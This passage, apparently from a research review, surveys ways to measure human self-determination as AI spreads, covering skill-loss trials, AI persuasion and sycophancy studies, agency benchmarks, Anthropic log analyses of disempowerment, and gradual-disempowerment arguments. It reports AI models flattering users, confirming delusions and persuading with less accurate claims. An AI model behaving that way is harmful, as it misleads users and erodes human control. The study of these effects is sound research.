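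After a month, people who used the warmer versions were also 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, although the versions differed only in manner. Public opinion on the moral standing of AI therefore depends partly on how companies design AI systems, so it is poor evidence of whether those systems have moral standing.

Attachment seems the most likely of these effects to hold across a whole society, since it grew within a month in a broad sample and was strongest with moderately warm models, not much warmer than typical models released in 2025. The effect on time with other people is much harder to predict, because a trial participant's friends are still available. If most people had AI companions, even someone who never used one could see less of their friends because those friends stayed at home. Researchers could look for this by randomising whole schools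 or towns instead of individuals.

### Who leads in a joint task

Authority in human-AI relations needs a different scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews ways to classify AI systems. Some of the scales it covers run from a system that can do one automated task to one that does everything without oversight, and others are based on what the user still does. The review also separates autonomy, or how far a system acts without the user's involvement, from capability, or how well it performs. An evaluator should therefore not assume that people in a vision take orders from AI just because the AI is better at everything. The description of the vision has to specify who sets the goals and who can stop the work.

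Small changes in whether the person or the AI takes the lead affect how much control people feel they have. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of replying to formal emails: without AI, by giving an AI instructions, and by answering an AI's questions. People who answered the AI's questions reported a much weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The effect was very large (0.88 compared with working alone and 0.77 compared with giving instructions, where 1 is the maximum), but judging from the reported statistics, the study had only about 12 participants.

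In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied control over an AI partner by having 116 people play a cooking game alongside an AI chef. Players earned a bonus for every dish the pair delivered. With one partner, players could encourage or discourage particular jobs, such as putting onions in the pot. A second partner had fixed settings that players could see, and a third had hidden settings. Everyone played three rounds with each partner in a given kitchen and then chose a partner for a final round.

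Players were most likely to choose the AI partner they could adjust, even after the researchers allowed for differences in score. On a 21-point scale, they rated it 1.4 points more enjoyable than the partner with hidden settings. Delivering one more dish raised enjoyment by a similar amount, 1.2 points. In three of the five kitchens, players also tended to make the AI specialise in one job, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think players wanted a partner they could predict.

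This is evidence that people value leading for its own sake, at least a little, but it doesn't show how much they would give up to lead. Losing one dish in a short game is a small sacrifice, and the sacrifice would grow if the AI became far better than its human partner. At work, employers would decide who leads, and an employer paid by the dish might prefer that the AI lead.

### Skill kept without the tool

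One obvious measure of individual self-determination is what people can still do without the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 Americans to solve 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning.

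On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who never had it. The assistant users also skipped more problems (20 percent against 11), although there was no penalty for guessing. The gap between the average scores is 0.45 times the typical spread of individual scores (Cohen's d = −0.45). If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who never had the assistant will do better about 62 percent of the time.

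Part of this gap came from a design flaw. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. They corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent (d = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

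One possible indicator of how much skill people keep is the ratio of unaided scores between those who have used AI and those who haven't. This gives 57/74, or 77 percent, in the first experiment and 92 percent in the second. The second experiment, which had the better design, found less than half as much loss.

How people use the assistant may matter more than whether they have one. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the few who ignored it solved 89 percent, which suggests that more able or more determined people asked for less help.

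Other experiments differ on how large the loss is and whether there is one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, though participants again chose whether to ask. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no harm once the assistant was gone, and modest gains for less educated participants. Its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they tested memory of that task more than the ability to do a new one.

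These results are not enough to predict the effects of decades of use. A 13-minute session might understate the loss, because people who never practise may never learn. It might also overstate the loss, because some of the drop may come from annoyance at losing the tool. In a society with reliable AI, people might never need to solve fraction problems alone, just as few people now need to do long division.

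Losing a skill matters for self-determination when people need it to judge what the AI tells them or to manage without the AI's owner. Someone who can't read a contract has to trust whoever supplies the AI that reads it for them. An evaluator could therefore leave out most skills and ask which ones the people in a vision would need to check their AI systems or switch suppliers.

### Resistance to being steered

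Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far AI can move political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

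The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people by nearly 12 points compared with the control group. A conversation was about 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and over a third of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than one point, and training mattered more. When the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, a small open model became about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

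A person who never changes their mind would score perfectly on resistance to persuasion while ignoring every good argument. A better indicator would compare how far people move after true claims with how far they move after false ones. Someone who moves 10 points after both true and false claims would count as easy to steer, while someone who moves 10 points after true claims and 2 after false ones would count as mostly learning.

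The participants were paid, and many people would never choose to argue about politics with a chatbot, but a nine-minute conversation is also short compared with years of daily use. The effect on a whole society also depends on who does the persuading. If rival groups all have persuasive AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. If most people get their information from one company's assistant, nothing offsets its leaning, and concentrated ownership would directly lower self-determination.

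AI can also steer people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with either a flattering model or one that pushed back.

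On scales from 1 to 7, people who talked to the flattering model felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Many described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. Telling people the advice came from an AI didn't protect them from these effects.

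The trial had no neutral group, so it measures the gap between flattery and criticism but not how much each contributes to it. It is relevant to two of the measures, because advice that leaves someone surer of being right can also damage their relations with other people. The effect may well persist at scale, since users prefer flattery and companies competing for them have little reason to remove it. A vision in which everyone has a personal AI adviser therefore needs some reason why the adviser would disagree with its owner.

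### Testing the AI instead of the person

Trials with people are slow, and models change within months. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the models themselves. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their own future by acting in their environment, and scores models on six kinds of behaviour that should support it. For each behaviour, an AI playing the role of a user wrote 500 test messages. Another AI then takes marks off each reply for specified faults, such as giving a student the answer outright. The table shows the average scores of 25 models, out of a possible 100 percent.

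| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the key information that is missing | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual priority, even if it costs the user money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user didn't ask about | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39% |
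| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33% |

Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62 and 81 percent on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10 percent. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 percent in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12 and 24 percent in the Claude 4 generation. Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation.

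The scores depend on debatable judgments. The benchmark marks a model down for agreeing to be someone's companion, but an adult who has chosen an AI companion might see a refusal as the greater interference. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, they agreed with each other less than the AI judge agreed with their average. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a leaderboard or a target. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark can't detect dependence that builds up over time.

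*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, in simulated conversations of up to six turns. An AI plays the user and keeps pressing for the harmful response. In tests of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour in 56 percent of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 44 percent. In tests of learning and skill, they showed the desired behaviour in 46 percent and avoided the harmful behaviour in 16 percent. In a typical failure, a model recommended one of two job offers before helping the user think about them. The models supported independent reasoning less often when the simulated user was a teenager.

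Because the simulated users were so persistent, these percentages probably overstate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They also can't show whether models have improved since HumanAgencyBench, because the two benchmarks used different tests. Both measure how models behave, so only trials with people can show whether a higher score gives users more control over their lives. Still, an evaluator could apply the six behaviours to an imagined society by asking, for example, whether its AI systems would leave important decisions to their users.

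### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers measure the sense of agency in two ways. One is to ask people directly, as in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots that uses a six-item questionnaire. The other is indirect and relies on how people perceive time. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to underestimate the time between their action and its result. Psychologists call this intentional binding and test it by asking people to estimate that time.

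Intentional binding and self-reports can give different results. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), people gave instructions that a computer then carried out. Intentional binding suggested that they felt they had caused the computer's first action but not the final outcome. When asked afterwards, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. People who delegate most of their lives to AI might therefore accept responsibility for the results without feeling that they had acted.

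Neither method measures actual control. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, though the odds are the same. Something similar can happen with AI when people have the final say. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write about politics with and without AI help. Readers thought the AI-assisted writers were more opinionated and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI's version even when they knew about them.

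The writers were arguably in control, since they knew the drawbacks and accepted them. Under self-determination theory, this would be autonomy if they truly endorsed the choice. The case for autonomy is weaker when people don't notice the influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier work in which writing assistants with built-in opinions changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their knowledge.

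*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over what an AI produces isn't enough to give a person control over what it does. A more demanding test is whether the system follows the new instruction when a user changes an earlier one. This test would detect an assistant that keeps acting on a user's outdated wishes, but not one that has shaped what the user wants.

Random assignment can detect that kind of influence. Suppose 1,000 people choose a pension fund with an AI assistant's help, and 900 of them say they felt in control. Half of them, picked at random, had an assistant that leaned towards fund A, and the rest had one that leaned towards fund B. If 70 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second choose A, the assistant's leaning decided the choice for at least 40 percent of the participants. All of them could have refused the advice, and a questionnaire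 about whether they felt in control would have missed the influence.

An evaluator can check whether the description of an imagined society says who decides which way its AI assistants lean, whether users can find out, and what happens when users reverse an instruction. If the author says only that people feel free, the evaluator should record actual control as "not stated".

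## Records of AI in use: conversations and institutions

Records of ordinary use show how often problems arise when people, rather than experimenters, choose what to discuss with an AI and for how long. AI companies hold the largest collections of these records and have begun to publish statistics from them. Records of how institutions use AI are much sparser, although they matter more for collective self-determination.

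### Disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that she holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values.

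Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the land is only scrub. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient whose doctor both explains the illness and controls the medicine. The patient may come to no harm, but a bad doctor could do a lot of damage.

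To protect privacy, the team used Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and people see summaries of large groups of them. A small model first discarded conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in three categories and summarised the relevant behaviour. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without quoting anyone at length.

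| Category | What a severe case looks like | Moderate or severe conversations that the team grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 7,200 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions in different parts of life to the AI | 13,172 |

Severe reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in the other two categories were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are also counted, action distortion is the most common category. At the 0.076 percent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

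Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, as did about 5 percent of those on health. The rate was under 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of all conversations.

Such low rates are hard to estimate because even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. If the model wrongly marked one in every 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in this sample, and it marked only about 1,140 conversations as showing severe reality distortion. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but that measure counts a moderate case marked as severe as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

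Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent, users had acted on the AI's instructions in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and regretted it at once. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

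The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. Anthropic adds in its summary that users tend to rate such exchanges poorly once they appear to have acted on them. That holds for actions and value judgments, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of self-determination.

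The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, even among conversations on the same subjects. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the replies that people would prefer. Researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an AI to take over someone's judgment. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common, so ordinary training with preference models may leave the problem roughly unchanged.

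### Delegation and collaboration

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations from February 2026 into five types. It counts two as automation, in which people give Claude an order ("translate this document") or ask for changes until the result is right. It counts the other three as augmentation, in which people develop a piece of work with Claude, have it check their work, or learn from it.

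Augmentation made up 52 percent of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 and 53 percent in February, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic reported in January that automation was dominant where companies had built Claude into their own software, but automation there had fallen sharply by February.

The index also rates how much Claude decides on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Between November and February this rating rose slightly in the app, even though collaboration also became slightly more common. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that Claude Code, a tool for longer independent tasks, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat but a single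 instruction in Claude Code.

Delegating more to AI does not by itself reduce self-determination. Someone who has Claude translate a letter still decides what it says and whether to send it, while someone who spends 50 messages asking whether to leave her husband, and then does what Claude suggests, may have handed over far more. Yet the index could well count the translation as automation and the conversation about the marriage as augmentation. The two kinds of data fit this reading, since people delegate a lot of software work but the potential for disempowerment is highest in conversations about relationships.

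*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same complaint about many proposed measures of AI's influence, and suggests combining statistics on use with interviews. Anthropic has partly done this by linking a survey of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. People who delegated most were more optimistic about their pay and job security, and were as likely as others to say they learn more with AI (68 percent of all respondents did). But people can feel they are learning while they lose a skill, which is why the randomised trials tested people after taking the assistant away.

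### The argument for gradual disempowerment

A person could stay in control of every conversation with AI and still live in a society that ordinary people no longer steer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI system rebelling.

It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly serve people today, although nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also just by being needed. A government that wants revenue, soldiers and officials has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

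If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and the influence people have from being needed will fade. Their deliberate influence will also weaken, because people without wages have less to spend and strikes achieve nothing if machines can do the work. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing rewards in ways that already harm people, such as profiting from content that keeps viewers watching but makes them miserable.

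Losses in one system then spread to the others. Companies that need few workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and the resulting laws can increase those profits. AI-made news and entertainment can make the changes seem normal. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could put even human survival at risk.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. It defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, which is a useful definition of collective self-determination.

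Other writers question the assumptions behind such scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenarios combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. A more basic doubt is whether states look after people because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously, apparently because they vote.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which get their income from natural resources instead of taxing their people. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, applies the comparison to governments that would tax AI capital instead of workers. It overstates the case by saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though neither government depends much on its citizens' consent. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) mentions Norway as a counterexample, because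 its oil fund plausibly benefits most citizens.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so its example suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income. But it is only a partial test, because Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, and every rich country so far has needed most of its adults.

### Signs that institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence over each system, and *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects statistics for this purpose. Possible indicators of this influence are how much the state depends on taxes on work, what share of decisions institutions make without human involvement, and how far policy responds to citizens.

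Taxes are the easiest to count. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. The state takes 40 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income, so it collects 32, three-quarters of it from workers. If workers' income falls to 40 while total income stays at 100, the state collects only 28. Raising the tax on capital to 26.7 percent would restore revenue to 32, but only half would then come from workers, so the government would have less financial need for them.

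*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models these shifts for EU member states. Pressure on public budgets rises in every scenario where spending responds to demand, but results for individual countries depend on technical choices. For example, self-employed people earn income from both their work and their equipment, and counting more of it as labour income more than halves the gap between Greece's tax rates on labour and capital. Using country-specific estimates of one parameter moves Ireland from fifth to fifteenth when countries are ranked by how much the pressure increases.

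There seems to be no official count of the decisions that institutions make without a person. Some of the closest figures come from AI companies' own work. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led under supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, the AI agents staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week, so employees build tools to monitor the agents. Supervision can therefore range from checking every result to glancing at a dashboard.

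Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking who makes up "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. For example, if five members of a nine-person planning board that decides by majority always vote as an AI system advises, its advice decides every case, although the minutes record nine human votes. If only three do, the advice passes only when at least two of the other six agree with it.

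To find out which situation a board is in, an evaluator would need to know how its members decide. A good test would be to add some files with deliberately bad recommendations to the ones they review, as airports do with fake weapons to test their screeners, and count how many the board catches. Counting how often members reject the advice isn't enough, since they would rarely reject good advice.

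Researchers have tried to measure how far policy responds to citizens in work unrelated to AI. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government then did. They found that average citizens' views had almost no effect of their own once they accounted for those of affluent people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway.

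AI would widen the gap between people getting the policies they want and causing those policies. A system that predicted public opinion well could give people what they want without asking them, and a persuasive one could shift opinion toward policies its owners had already chosen. In both cases policy would match opinion closely. Researchers would learn more about the public's influence by checking whether policy changes after people change their minds for reasons that neither the government nor the AI companies control.

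### Whether democracy scores would notice

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes some of the most widely used democracy scores. Some of its data are facts that staff can look up, such as who is allowed to vote. V-Dem asks experts on each country about matters of judgment, such as whether the media dare to criticise the government, and they choose from a short list of graded answers. It aims to have at least five experts for each question.

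Some experts are stricter than others, so one may call a problem "serious" where another calls it "minor". V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. The model can compare experts because some rate several countries and many rate the same invented cases. V-Dem then publishes an estimate for each country and year with a margin of uncertainty.

The electoral democracy index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1. They are elected officials (O), the right to vote (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (E):

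index = ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4) + ½ × (O × S × C × A × E)

Suppose a country scores 1 on everything except freedom of expression, where it scores 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8 and the product is 0.2, so the index is 0.5. Because of the product, one serious failing lowers the whole score a lot.

V-Dem publishes four further indices, which add other aspects of democracy to the electoral one. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) lists each country's averages for 1992 to 2022, including these:

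| Country | Electoral | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| United Kingdom | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ghana | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gabon | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a society in which elections continue but representatives only ratify recommendations from algorithms that nobody understands. If everyone can vote, the count is honest and the press is free, this society still scores 1 on all five components and therefore on the index.

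The deliberative index is more likely to register the change, because it covers how leaders justify their decisions and how widely they consult. It might fall if ministers justified decisions only by citing the AI's recommendation. But an AI system could also write excellent justifications, and experts judging the public debate would see nothing wrong. V-Dem could add a question about who shapes the options that officials vote on, though outside experts might struggle to answer it.

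*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to rate the power of the state and the power of society in twelve countries over time. It follows a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty depends on a balance between the two. India's final scores are about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, and Lebanon's are 4.8 and 1.9. Results that match the book's descriptions are weak confirmation, because the models may have learned from the book. The two scales also cannot represent an AI company more powerful than both the state and society.

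### Whether people could take decisions back

The main objection to counting any of this as a loss is that people may hand over decisions willingly and be free to take them back. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and patients let surgeons decide where to cut. They still govern themselves, because they chose whom to trust and can choose again. Voters who let an AI system draft the budget on the same terms are also exercising self-determination.

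People's right to take decisions back from AI is a good reply to anyone who simply counts AI decisions, but it is of little use if they are unable to exercise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, and it notes that they could still have formal authority. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could return decisions to people, which would require keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating.

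Early signs suggest that some of this expertise may become scarce. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical jobs make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. It also reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company that later stops using AI may need years to rebuild a department and train the people who would have learned the job there.

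Competition makes it even harder to go back from AI to human workers. A firm that returned work to slower, more expensive people could lose customers to firms that didn't, so each firm might keep using AI even if all of them would prefer to go back together.

People may also stop wanting to reverse a change. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences people use to judge it, so they may experience a change driven by AI as a change in what they want. Elections, boycotts and public consultations would then fail to detect the loss. The argument goes too far if it makes every new taste suspect, because people have always influenced each other's values. AI's influence is more worrying if a few companies control it and nobody can compare its effects with an alternative.

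Being unable to give up a technology isn't always a loss of self-determination. No modern country could give up electricity within a month, but electricity doesn't choose the country's policies. Revocability is a sensible requirement mainly where AI systems set goals, judge people or control the means of their own removal.

An institution could directly test how well it works without AI. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day. Once a year it switches the system off for two weeks, and its staff decide 300 claims a day, 30 percent of the usual number, with no more errors than usual. Five years later they manage only 100. AI still decides every claim in normal weeks, but the office has become much less able to work without it. To avoid delaying claims, the office could keep the system on and give staff a random sample to decide. Testing another company's system would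 show whether the office depends on AI in general or on one supplier.

An evaluator can look in a vision for who may withdraw a decision from an AI system, how long that would take, and who would still know how to make the decision. An author who says only that humans "remain in charge" has stated their legal right to withdraw decisions, but not whether they could do so in practice.

### What usage logs cannot see

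The conversation records cover one company's products, and other assistants behave differently and attract different people. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, but only a company with its own logs can apply them on the same scale. They also rated each conversation separately, so their results can't show dependence that builds up over months or what someone did after closing the app.

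The people in the records aren't typical either. Anthropic found that those who had signed up at least six months earlier gave Claude fewer direct orders and collaborated with it more, but the data didn't include people who had stopped using Claude in the meantime. In the linked survey, 12 percent of respondents were women and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics.

Logs don't show what people would have done without the AI. Someone who lets Claude decide whether she should end a relationship might otherwise have thought it through herself, or she might have obeyed a domineering friend. The logs would be the same in both cases, but Claude reduced her self-determination only in the first.

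Many of the people affected by AI never appear in a chat log. A man whose girlfriend uses a chatbot to write him loving messages has no chat log of his own, and neither does an applicant whom a bank's software turns down. *I started with a workplace question* calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep over them. Building those indicators would require records from banks, ministries and courts, including records of cases in which an official could have overruled the system but didn't.

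## Surveys and public deliberation: which futures people choose

To learn which futures people would choose, researchers have to describe some and ask, because usage records only show what people do with the AI they already have. The answers depend heavily on the question. Since early 2025, for instance, polls have put American support for a public wealth fund anywhere from 36 to 71 percent.

### Jobs, income and the reasons for sharing

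The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* covers the eighth round of Global Dialogues, an online survey whose participants also write their reasons and vote on each other's. For this round, the project and Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on ways to share the wealth AI creates, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries.

Participants imagined that AI handled most tasks and chose between two societies. In one, everyone had a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone had a guaranteed income and work was no longer central. Participants preferred the guaranteed job by 52 percent to 39, but by only 47 to 41 in North America. People who were struggling financially also preferred it, though those who disliked their current job split about evenly. Part of the appeal may come from the shorter hours and better conditions, since the question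 doesn't separate these from the job itself.

People who chose jobs wrote mostly about purpose, identity and companionship, while people who chose income wrote that they could do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Both groups wanted some purpose in life but disagreed about whether that takes a job. Harsher arguments against a guaranteed income divided people far more. For example, 10 percent of Buddhist participants agreed that it would breed "laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75 percent of participants in Indonesia. But the average country had only 16 participants, so figures for a single country are probably very rough.

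The answers also suggest a criterion for meaningful work, which the four measures leave out. When people picked their top three priorities for the future, 43 percent included healthcare, 38 percent food and water, and 35 percent meaningful work. About 67 percent said their current job makes a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 27 percent said it met their own definition of a good job. The number of people with jobs in a vision would therefore be a poor measure of whether it offers what these participants want. An evaluator could add a separate entry on how people in the vision spend their days and whether anyone else needs what they do.

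Two answers about sharing the gains seem to contradict each other. If AI automated many jobs, 57 percent wanted their community to get free public services, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, and 10 percent wanted cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and 9 percent chose government grants or better public services.

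The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. About 56 percent of respondents distrusted their own government, and corruption was the most common worry about an AI wealth fund. This may be right, but the two questions differ in other ways. Someone could want their own country to run hospitals and still not want a worldwide fund to send money through 190 governments. Researchers could test this by asking everyone about the same services and randomly varying whether a trusted or a distrusted body runs them.

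Participants also chose a reason for sharing AI's benefits. Forty-six percent said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent that it displaces workers, and 13 percent that companies trained it on people's data without consent. In the Middle East and North Africa, compensation for lost jobs was the most common reason, at 50 percent.

The reason for sharing affects what an evaluator should measure. If sharing is compensation, the relevant figure is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If AI is a common inheritance, everyone has a claim, including people who never had a job to lose, and the natural rule is an equal share for each person. But when budgets were limited, 55 percent of participants would give more to fewer people in real need instead of spreading the money thinly, and 64 percent would start with the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused their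 poverty. Many participants seem to think of AI as everyone's property and still want to distribute its proceeds as prioritarians would.

When asked who should run a global fund, 52 percent of respondents preferred a small team of experts while the fund was small, but 69 percent wanted a large representative council once it reached global scale. Asked how to choose the council's members, 48 percent said by expertise, 34 percent by election and 11 percent by government appointment. An evaluator who scored collective self-determination by checking for elections would therefore mark down a council chosen by expertise, even though that was the most popular choice.

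All these figures come from people with reliable internet access who signed up with Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. About 67 percent were under 35, and 98 percent came across AI at least weekly. The Collective Intelligence Project calls the exercise a structured dialogue, not a representative poll. The young sample may understate support for jobs, because participants aged 56 to 65 were especially likely to agree that a guaranteed income leads to idleness.

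### Adding costs and forcing choices

People can easily support a principle when it doesn't require giving anything up, so the survey described in Fathom's *AI Governance* also asked about trade-offs. Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans online in early 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated how important each of twenty principles was for a good future with AI. They then rated the principles again with drawbacks attached, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Finally, they chose between principles that might conflict.

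In the first stage, 90 percent rated child safety "very important". Accountability for harm, verifiable standards, and AI that supports human reasoning instead of replacing it also ranked near the top. Community input in AI decisions (43 percent), cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits (40 percent) and public AI infrastructure (36 percent) ranked lowest. Adding costs changed little for the leading principles. About 87 percent still considered accountability important, and 86 percent still considered trust and verification important.

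That second stage is a weaker test than it looks because people can call all twenty principles important, even considering their costs, without having to give any up. The forced choices are more informative.

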